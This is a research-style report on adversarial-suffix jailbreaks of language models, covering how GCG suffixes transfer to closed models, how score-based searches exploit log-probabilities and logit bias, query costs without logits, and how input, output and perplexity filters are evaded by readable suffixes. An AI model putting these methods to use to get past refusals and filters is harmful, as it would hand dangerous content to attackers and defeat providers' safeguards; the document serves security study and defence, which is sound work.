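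The most optimistic recent claim for transfer comes from *SlotGCG* (2026), which spreads the adversarial tokens through the prompt instead of putting them all at the end. The paper trained universal tokens on Vicuna-7B alone and tested them with the 388 requests from 2023 on targets that included the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports harmful answers to most of the requests and effective transfer to closed models, with success rates comparable to or higher than those of the original suffixes. This is evidence against the view that transfer has died out. However, the original rates ranged from 2.1% to 86.6% depending on the target, so a comparable rate could be low or high.

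*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.33% of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. Without suffixes, 16.33% of the requests to GPT-4.1 already succeeded, so the suffixes roughly doubled the rate. PAIR and a related method, TAP, which don't use gibberish suffixes, also failed on every request to GPT-5. The strongest version of the paper's own attack, which works on the meaning of the prompt rather than on particular tokens, succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5.

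A test from June 2026 covers more closed models but used a different kind of attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection into agents, which are models that use tools such as email on a person's behalf. They used GCG to find 30 tokens, 15 to go before and 15 to go after an instruction hidden in an email or document. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the instruction, for instance by sending the email the attacker wanted.

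Tokens made on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, were tried unchanged on seven other models. Some were fitted to a single task, and others, called universal tokens, were fitted to many.

| Target | Single-task tokens | Universal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where the attack was made | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
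| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

The attack kept roughly a third to three quarters of its success rate within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but nearly always failed on models outside it. These rates overstate the attack's success, because Hofer and colleagues tested only cases that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

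These numbers do not apply directly to harmful requests made to a chatbot. The agent test is harder for the attacker in one respect, because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details. GPT-5 often asked the user for more information instead of acting, which stopped the injection but would not stop a model from writing a harmful answer. The test is also easier in that safety training does not teach a model to refuse to send emails. But task difficulty can't explain the whole drop, because the larger Qwen models faced the same tasks and followed the hidden instruction much more often.

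Some of the drop reflects GPT-5's general resistance. TAP could query GPT-5 directly and still succeeded in under 5% of attempts, but GCG did even worse. Hofer and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which none of the 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model worked on any closed model. Their own test used only one source model, which they acknowledge is a big limitation, whereas Zou and colleagues had trained on several at once to improve transfer. The test also doesn't show whether an attacker would do better with an open model from the target's own maker, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS for GPT-5 or Google's Gemma for Gemini.

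A brief search found no published test of transferred suffixes on a chat model released in 2026. The closed models in the tests above date from 2025 or earlier, and none of these papers reports a success rate for a consumer app. Judging by the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a suffix made on one small open model would probably fail on nearly every request to a current chat product, but this is an extrapolation.

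### How scoring inflates the rates

Part of the apparent decline since 2023 could come from stricter scoring, because a loose rule makes any suffix look more effective. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks on open models twice, once with the refusal-phrase rule and once with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Target | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
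| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Harmful code | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful code | 80.6% | 63.4% |

These were direct attacks, with full access to each model's gradients, but the same error affects transfer tests. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success added between 17 and 31 percentage points to the success rate. This rule can also make a change to the attack look like an improvement when it isn't. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse candidate to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate under the refusal-phrase rule from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed the same within the margin of error. They dropped the refusal-phrase rule for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning rarely contains phrases such as "I'm sorry" even when it does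 not comply.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) also found that weak judges made transfer look much more common than it was.

Keyword scoring alone does not account for the 2023 results. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. Success rates without an attack were 0% to 8%, which suggests that this rule passed few harmless replies. But it did not require answers to be correct or useful, so some of the successes would probably fail a modern judge.

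False positives do the most damage when an attack rarely works. Suppose that 1% of attacks truly succeed, and that a judge recognises all of these but also wrongly passes 5% of the failures. The measured rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 6%

and about five out of six reported successes are false. Hofer and colleagues saw something like this with GPT-5-mini, which they used to guide TAP. When the target was Qwen3-4B, 52.3% of the attacks that GPT-5-mini rated as successful really were. When the target was GPT-5, only 29.4% were. Some of these errors arose because the judge saw only the agent's first response, and the attack failed later. The transfer rates in their table are free of this problem, since a program checked what the agent had actually done. A rate of a few per cent that rests only on a language model's verdict deserves much less trust.

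### Transfer between open models

Tests on open models are more detailed because researchers can try every pairing and also attack each target directly. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) made GCG suffixes on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters and tried them on all five, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as judge. In each cell below, the left-hand figure is the success rate with the suffix at the end of the request. The right-hand figure also counts requests where the same string worked only when moved to the start.

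| Suffix made on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% / 12% | 0% / 0% | 33% / 39% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% / 27% | 45% / 46% | 34% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 52% |
| Mistral | 11% / 13% | 1% / 1% | 94% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 63% |
| Llama 2 | 20% / 25% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 59% | 40% / 41% | 24% / 73% |
| Vicuna | 10% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 34% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

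Whether a suffix transfers depends much more on the target model than on the model it was made on. Suffixes made on other models worked on at least a third of requests to Mistral, whichever model they came from, but never on Llama 2. Yet 40% of the suffixes made with Llama 2's own gradients worked on it. A model can therefore resist every transferred suffix and still be vulnerable to one made for it. Although none of the transferred suffixes worked on GPT-5, others could still work, but an attacker would probably have to search on GPT-5 itself to find them.

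The high figures for Vicuna need some caution. Moving the string to the start, which is a second attempt, raised the success rate of the Llama 2 suffixes from 24% to 73%. Nguyen and colleagues, using a language-model judge, had found that Vicuna answers about 24% of harmful requests with no suffix. The two studies used different judges and test sets, but borrowed suffixes in their normal position may have added little or nothing on Vicuna.

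*SALSA* reports similar rates for GCG on two of these targets, 21% on Vicuna and 43% on Mistral. It reports 22% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues found no successes on the smaller version. This gap is a reason not to treat any single transfer rate as a fixed property of a model.

### Why suffixes transfer, and why they fail

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some suffixes transfer to other models and some don't. Experiments on open models have tested three of them: training on another model's outputs, similar internal representations, and suffixes that capture the model's attention. The evidence that suffixes overfit to the surrogate model is mostly observational. One small comparison examines the effect of reasoning before the answer, and none of the papers discussed here isolates the effect of a hidden system prompt.

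Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, a process called distillation. In image recognition, attacks were already known to transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If this explanation is right, the 2023 results are better evidence about GPT-3.5, whose answers had been used to train an open model, than about closed models in general. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling other closed models and seeing whether the attack improved.

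Angell and colleagues tested on open models whether suffixes transfer better from a model trained to imitate the target. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They sent the teacher no harmful requests for this training, and they mixed in some of the student's own refusals to keep it from forgetting how to refuse. They did this with three pairs of models, using GCG to make suffixes on each student before and after the training. In all three pairs, the suffixes made after training worked better on the teacher.

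This is good evidence that imitation causes transfer, because the researchers changed only the student. It is also the most worrying result for closed models, because anyone can collect their harmless answers. At the 100 messages a day assumed earlier, collecting 52,000 answers through a chat window would take about 17 months. An API is much faster, and fewer answers might be enough, since most of the gain in similarity came early in the training. But the researchers didn't try this on a closed model, and the method barely changed the similarity between models of the same family, which was already high.

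**Similar internal representations.** A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, before it writes anything. If two models arrange prompts in much the same way, a string that pushes one of them off course may push the other off course too. To measure this, Angell and colleagues fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others that the model placed closest to it. The similarity of two models is the overlap of their lists:

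similarity = neighbour pairs on both lists / neighbour pairs on either list

If a prompt has 100 neighbours in each of two models and 60 are the same in both, there are 140 different neighbours and the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Over all prompts, the distillation experiment raised the overlap between one pair of models from 0.28 to 0.42.

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts and ten replies to each. The more alike two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. However, most of the prompts came from 33 general jailbreak strategies, such as role-play and encoding tricks, and were not gradient-made suffixes.

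For GCG suffixes, similarity between models seems to predict better transfer only within a model family. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models using a different measure of similarity. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and GCG transfer was +0.91, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. That fits what Hofer and colleagues found with Qwen. If a target has no open model in its family, choosing the most similar surrogate may not help an attacker.

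Wertheizer and colleagues then trained models to represent harmful prompts less like another model does. On Mistral, this cut the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. The full method also pushes the model towards refusing, which could account for some of the drop. Moving the representations apart without that push still brought success close to zero, but it garbled the model's ordinary answers. A provider may therefore be able to make transfer fail on purpose. Ordinary safety training that happens to have a similar effect could also partly explain the low rates on recent closed models, though nobody outside the companies can check that.

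Two papers on fine-tuned models suggest different answers. *One Leak Away* (2025) used an open base model's representations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on unseen versions that developers had adapted from it, with about 75% accuracy or better. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that the success rate of suffixes made on a base model fell to zero on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights. Suffixes made on the adapted versions did almost as badly on the base model. A company that builds a chat product on an open model might therefore be exposed or fairly safe, depending on how it adapted the model.

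**Suffixes that capture attention.** In a language model, attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes on the small open model Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

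The suffixes acted mainly on a few tokens that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. In successful attacks, these tokens took in information mostly from the suffix and very little from the harmful request. When Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the connection from the suffix to these tokens, the attack nearly always failed. When they copied the tokens' attention output from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections lowered GCG's success rate from about 60% to between 9% and 24% on three open models.

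These interventions show convincingly how a suffix works inside one model and why a strong one works on many requests, but not why it would work on a different model. Eddoubi and colleagues also found that adversarial strings placed at the start of the prompt could succeed while the model's attention stayed mostly on the request, so capturing attention cannot be the only mechanism.

A long search may overfit to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that only the surrogate has. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. In the first half of their run on four models, the loss fell and success on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened out and success on closed models started to fall. The suffix with the lowest loss, which they kept for their main tests, may therefore not have been the one that transferred best.

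An attacker can reduce overfitting by training on more surrogates or by stopping early. The surrogate's loss does not show when to stop, so the attacker has to try suffixes from different stages of the run on the target, or on other open models that stand in for it. This takes only a few extra messages, so overfitting by itself is a smaller obstacle than the difference between model families. But because an earlier suffix may work better on the target, a test that uses only the final one can understate what an attacker could achieve.

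Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which could lead them to refuse before they reach the agreeable opening that GCG aims for. The only direct comparison here is between the two versions of Qwen3-235B in Hofer and colleagues' test. Attacks succeeded less often on the reasoning version, with rates of 21.7% instead of 24.4% for single-task tokens and 22.3% instead of 29.6% for universal ones. The difference is modest, the test measured prompt injection, and the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain why almost all the attacks on GPT-5 failed.

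A suffix tuned to one exact prompt could stop working when a provider puts a hidden system prompt, possibly several pages long, in front of it. A universal suffix may be less sensitive to the text before it, because it already has to work after many different requests. The size of either effect can't be known without a controlled test. An attacker could estimate it by trying a suffix on open models with a range of invented system prompts, but could find out whether the suffix works with a particular product's prompt only by sending it to that product.

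## How much an attacker can learn without logits

When a suffix made on an open model fails on a closed one, the attacker can still try to search on the closed model directly. To do this, the attacker has to work out which of many nearly identical candidates did best. The number of queries needed depends mostly on how clearly the closed model's output shows the differences between them.

### What log-probabilities give a search

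In the toy model described earlier, one token swap made "Sure" more likely, but a refusal remained the most likely reply. An API that returns log-probabilities shows this gain immediately, so the attacker can keep the swap and try the next one.

At temperature zero, the attacker can't see this change in probability from the text alone. If the software samples at random, "Sure" appears in about one reply in 24 before the swap and one in four after it, so the attacker has to send the same message many times to notice the difference.

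### The score-based attacks of 2024

A score-based attack uses numbers that the target returns to guide its search. GCG is easy to convert into one because it uses gradients only to shortlist candidate suffixes. An attacker without the weights needs another way to generate candidates and a way to get the loss from an API.

Three papers from 2024 describe attacks that don't need a model's full logits. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues) introduced Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ). *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues) introduced the Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion) used plain random search.

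| Attack | What replaces GCG's gradient shortlist | How it scores candidates on the target | API features used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCQ | Random swaps, filtered by an open model's loss | Loss on a complete harmful string | Top-5 log-probabilities and logit bias | 79.6% of 574 strings on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, for at most 10 cents each |
| PAL | An open model's gradients, then its loss | Loss on as much of the opening as any candidate gets right | Top-5 log-probabilities and logit bias | 84% and 74% of 50 requests on two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo |
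| Random search | Random changes to a few neighbouring tokens | Log-probability of the first reply token | Top-20 log-probabilities | 96% of 50 requests on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on GPT-4o |

Logit bias is an API setting that adds a number chosen by the user to a token's logit before the softmax. It mattered because OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, and "Sure" is rarely among them when a model is about to refuse. An attacker could add a large bias to push "Sure" onto the list, then correct for the bias. In the toy model before the swap, a bias of 5 raises the logit of "Sure" from 1 to 6. The returned log-probability of "Sure" is then 2 higher than that of "I", and subtracting the bias gives the true gap of −3. Without the bias, "I" has a log-probability of −0.17, so "Sure" must have a log-probability of −3.17.

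PAL stays closest to GCG. In each round, Sitawarin and colleagues used Vicuna-7B's gradients to propose 128 candidates, kept the 32 with the lowest loss on Vicuna, and scored only those on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The intended openings of the model's replies averaged about 18 tokens, and scoring each token could take two queries, so 25,000 queries would have lasted only 21 rounds. They saved most of these queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the intended opening. Successful attacks on the older version of GPT-3.5-Turbo then took a median of 1,200 queries and cost 40 cents on average.

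PAL succeeded on 84% of requests to the older version and 74% to the newer one. Two of the researchers read every reply to decide whether it was harmful. TAP, which uses only the target's text output, had reached 80% and 58% on the same two versions with fewer than 30 queries on average. Log-probabilities gave PAL a larger advantage on Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on 48% of requests and TAP on 4%.

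Hayase and colleagues tested GCQ on the harder task of making a model print an exact harmful string. In their tests on open models, transferred GCG suffixes never did this, but GCQ succeeded for 38.8% of the strings on Vicuna-7B, using the larger Vicuna-13B as its open model. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the open model was a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. A suffix optimised only on such a model would be of little use, because the model has no refusals to overcome. The search still worked because it used the target's own log-probabilities to choose which candidates to keep.

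The headline result also depended heavily on the starting point. Hayase and colleagues began each search with a string tailored to its target, and 28% of the targets needed no search. When they started from random tokens, only two of 20 searches succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was also probably easier to attack this way than a chat model, because it is a text-completion model and tends to continue whatever pattern it is given.

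Andriushchenko and colleagues needed neither an open model nor logit bias. They wrote a prompt template by hand, added a 25-token suffix and changed a few tokens at a time, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word. A search on a difficult request could start from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. The template alone succeeded on 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and the search raised this to 96%. On GPT-4o, a customised template reached 72% alone and 100% with the search. The often-quoted 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo came entirely from the template, so it isn't evidence of how much log-probabilities help an attacker.

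"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested Claude with prompts optimised on GPT-4, because Anthropic's API did not return the log-probabilities that its suffix search needed. The prompts worked on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus. A provider that hides its log-probabilities may therefore still be exposed if a competitor's model returns them. However, the prompts also included a handwritten template, so the suffix may have contributed little.

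The experiments also suggest that losing the gradient hurts an attacker less than losing the score. Sitawarin and colleagues made several small improvements to GCG and tested the new version on Llama-2-7B, both with gradients and with random candidates instead. After 1,000 rounds, the model produced the intended opening in 94% of cases with gradients and 78% without, compared with 56% for the original GCG. Ciosek and colleagues' later results with predicted gradients agree with this.

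### How providers narrowed access

OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the tokens in the prompt as well as the reply. An attacker could put the desired opening of the reply in the prompt and get its entire loss from one query. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI removed this option around September 2023. Access widened again in December 2023, when OpenAI made its models' predicted probabilities available through the API, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues.

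The next restriction followed an attack unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used log-probabilities and logit bias to copy part of a closed model. A language model's last step multiplies a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers by a large matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 logits, but they can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. By collecting the logits for enough different prompts, the researchers could count these ways, which gave them the model's width, and then recover the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

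Carlini and colleagues recovered the last-layer matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. Their attack does not make GCG possible on the target, because computing gradients requires the weights of every layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last one.

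They told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting which tokens' log-probabilities the API returned. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this made PAL and GCQ ineffective on OpenAI's models, but Hayase and colleagues say that, as of May 2024, an attacker could still work out the hidden values with repeated queries, at a much higher cost. Random search didn't depend on logit bias, and it succeeded on a version of GPT-4o dated two months after the change.

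Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias would not hide the logits. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model starts to choose it, and the bias needed is the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits this way using only the model's chosen tokens, and their best method took 3.7 queries per logit. With top-5 log-probabilities as well, they needed one query for every four logits. An attacker can therefore learn a lot from text alone if they can set logit biases, which a chat window does not normally allow.

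Each restriction also limits developers, some of whom use logit bias to keep a model's output within a fixed set of words or to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested milder options, such as replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens or refusing any query that asks for both logit bias and log-probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues thought removing both features would make an API significantly less useful, and noted that it would not stop attacks such as TAP that need only text.

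### Which models return log-probabilities now

By October 2026, the leading providers' newest models had mostly stopped returning log-probabilities, or had never done so.

| Models | Log-probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Anthropic: Claude models | Apparently not |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | Apparently not |
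| Google: Gemini 2.5 series | Conflicting reports |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, whose developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove every request for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The rule seems to predate GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor writes that no reasoning model has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that says the same.

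Log-probabilities would also be less useful to an attacker if the model reasoned before replying. The probability that a reply begins with "Sure" depends on that reasoning, which can differ each time, so the attacker would need to average over many runs.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the settings for log-probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored". The page covers only a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API run on Claude, but the layer would presumably return log-probabilities if Claude's own API did. Sitawarin and colleagues found that Anthropic offered neither feature in 2024.

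Google has both added and removed access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Later, a developer called J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why newer models didn't return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply said this was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models", but it is unclear whether the person who replied works for Google. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a user in an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped for version 2.5 as well. Google may have switched them off and on again, or the two developers may have used different versions.

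Developers notice when log-probabilities are missing. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer describes using them as an easy way to measure how confident the model is when it classifies items. The model returns the same text whether it gives a label 51% or 99% probability, so without log-probabilities the developer can't tell which answers a person should check.

All of this applies to APIs. Consumer chat windows don't show log-probabilities or let users set logit bias, even if the API for the same model does. An attacker could still run a score-based search on an API that exposes log-probabilities and paste the result into the chat product. That would be a transfer attack from a model very similar to the target, although the product's system prompt and filters could still stop it. This route is largely closed for OpenAI's newest models, because the two strongest return no log-probabilities and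 the others return them only in a mode that a chat product might not use.

### The cost of learning from text alone

Someone with only a chat window can estimate how well a suffix works by sending the same message repeatedly and counting the successes. Suppose the current suffix succeeds 1% of the time and a candidate succeeds 2% of the time. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of replies needed for each suffix:

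n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that two equally good suffixes would look different only one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 0.01 and 0.02, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

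A single query could be enough to make the same comparison if the API returned log-probabilities. Doubling a probability raises its logarithm by about 0.69. When Hayase and colleagues sent the same query 1,000 times, the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.068, so an improvement of 0.69 would be easy to detect.

A naive copy of GCG would need about 590 million replies, 2,300 for each of its 256,000 evaluations. At the 100 messages a day assumed earlier, this would take around 16,000 years.

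The figure is rough and depends heavily on the starting success rate. The table applies the formula to other cases in which a candidate doubles the success rate.

| Success rate of the current suffix | Success rate of the candidate | Replies needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

The improvement in log-probability is the same in every row. Text feedback therefore helps least at the beginning, when the model almost always refuses and the attacker most needs guidance. Against a well-trained model, the first suffix could succeed far less than 0.1% of the time, and the attacker might see only refusals for months.

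The calculation also underestimates the attacker's difficulty, because with 512 candidates in a round and a 5% significance level, about 13 useless ones would appear to be improvements by chance.

A sensible attacker would not copy GCG this literally. A search can drop candidates that look poor after a few replies and collect more replies for the promising ones. It can also make some wrong choices, since the next round can undo a bad swap. The attacker can screen candidates on an open model before sending any to the target, as in PAL. If a search needed only PAL's median of 1,200 queries and each took 2,300 replies to replace, the total would fall to about 2.8 million replies. That would still take about 76 years at 100 messages a day, but it is roughly 200 times less than the naive figure.

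Larger changes to the prompt take even fewer queries to evaluate. GCG's single-token swaps usually change the success rate very little, and small differences take many replies to detect. An attack that rewrites the whole prompt can raise the success rate from almost zero to half, which is noticeable after a handful of replies. This is probably why TAP needed only a few dozen queries against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against token-by-token suffix search in a chat window, but not against attacks that learn from text replies in general.

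An attacker can also get more than a yes or no from each reply. When an API offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, Sitawarin and colleagues suggest scoring the reply's text, either with another language model or by its similarity to a desired answer. How well this works depends on what the reply contains.

### What a text reply still reveals

A chat product can stop a harmful request with a refusal written by the model, a visible block by a separate filter, or an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. There is little direct evidence on how much each response helps a suffix search, so we have to infer this from how the attacks work.

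The wording of a refusal can show why the attempt failed. A reply that mentions the dangerous part of the request shows that the model parsed the request, while a reply asking for clarification suggests that the suffix garbled it, as happened when Zou and colleagues sent their longest suffix to GPT-4. This helps a person decide what to rewrite, but it is much less useful for choosing between two suffixes that differ by one token, because the wording also varies by chance between replies.

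A provider could make refusals less informative by using one fixed sentence for all of them. This would harm ordinary users more often than attackers, because the people who get refused include nurses asking about overdoses and novelists writing about crime. An explanation helps them see what led to a mistaken refusal and ask again. Without one, they would have to guess, and some would give up on a legitimate question.

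A visible block carries less detail but is usually more consistent. It shows that a filter stopped the message, rather than the chat model refusing. One block doesn't reveal how close the message came to passing, although Davies and colleagues' search worked with this signal alone. If the filter gives the same verdict every time, the attacker also doesn't have to repeat the query, as they would when replies are randomly sampled.

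Providers could disguise a block as an ordinary refusal, or let the filter flag a message silently and act later. An attacker who gets a disguised block still learns that the attempt failed, but not which part of the system stopped it. Silent flagging hides more, but a harmful answer may get through before the provider acts. Both options are worse than an open block for someone whose harmless message the filter catches, because they don't know a filter was involved and have nothing specific to report or appeal.

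Partial answers are probably the most useful of the three to an attacker. The models that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked gave vague replies, fictional replies, and replies that agreed to help but then described something harmless. A human reader or a second language model can rank such replies by how much they reveal, so the attacker gets a graded score from text alone.

In one respect, this score is better than the log-probability of a chosen opening, because it reflects the harmful content itself. Only six of the 37 successful PAL attacks on the newer version of GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the intended opening word for word. In the other 31, the model gave harmful content in its own words, and a search that scored only the opening would have undervalued those responses.

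A provider could remove this signal by making the model either answer in full or refuse completely, and by holding back each reply until a filter has checked all of it. Users would then wait longer for the first words and lose useful partial answers. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs the warning, even if the model leaves out the chemistry behind it.

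## What server-side filters do to suffix attacks

A chat product can check a message before the model reads it and check the reply before the user sees it. A GCG search on an open chat model doesn't include these checks, so even if a suffix makes the product's model comply, the product may still block the message or the reply.

### One message through a filtered product

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as an input filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter. Suppose someone pastes a harmful request with a GCG suffix into a product built this way.

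The input filter checks the message first. GCG leaves the request unchanged, so the message contains a harmful request in plain words, followed by a string that people don't normally type. Either could be enough for the filter to block it.

If the message passes, it goes to a model, but the user may not know which one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each conversation to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller versions taking over when a user reaches a usage limit. Someone who pastes the same suffix twice may therefore be testing it on two different models.

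If the suffix works and the model starts to answer, the output filter checks the answer. A filter that takes only the answer as input never processes the suffix, and the better the jailbreak worked, the more obvious the harmful content is. Because users expect to watch a reply appear, the filter may have to classify it before it is complete. Anthropic's first output classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates after every token whether the whole reply will be harmful, and stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps any text that appeared before that.

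The provider can also record suspicious exchanges and review them later. This can cost the attacker the account even when the answer got through.

To optimize a suffix against both the model and a filter, an attacker would need a copy of the filter, a similar open model, or many attempts on the product.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra checks could matter. If a suffix overcomes the model's refusal half the time, and each filter misses one harmful message in ten, the attack succeeds in

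0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%

of attempts, provided that the three outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since a request that looks innocent to one filter may look innocent to the other as well. The calculation also assumes an attacker who makes no effort to deal with the filters.

### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter aimed at gibberish doesn't try to understand the message. It measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

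perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

where the sum runs over all n tokens. In words, the filter averages the negative log-probabilities of the tokens and raises *e* to that average. The table applies the formula to two invented strings of four tokens.

| Text | Probability of each token | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.50 | about 4.5 |
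| Random-looking suffix | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 | 8.06 | about 3,200 |

Any threshold between the two would separate them. But averaging over a whole message can hide a short suffix in a long text. If 20 tokens like those in the second row followed 200 like those in the first, the perplexity of the whole message would be only about 8. A filter can avoid this by also measuring short stretches of the text, or windows, and blocking the message if any window has too high a perplexity.

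Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions soon after Zou and colleagues published GCG. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that the suffix, not the request, would trigger the filter. On five open models, the filter caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes.

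Jain and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the filter by adding a term for low perplexity to GCG's loss. The search couldn't find suffixes that both had low perplexity and broke the model. As the weight on perplexity increased, the attack soon did worse than the same harmful requests with no suffix. They noted that this contrasts with image recognition, where an attacker can adjust many continuous numbers and usually satisfy a second condition too. They limited their conclusion to the search methods available at the time.

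### Readable suffixes

Better methods arrived within weeks. *AutoDAN* (2023), a gradient-based attack with the same name as the genetic algorithm mentioned earlier, produced readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A perplexity filter would have had to flag more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

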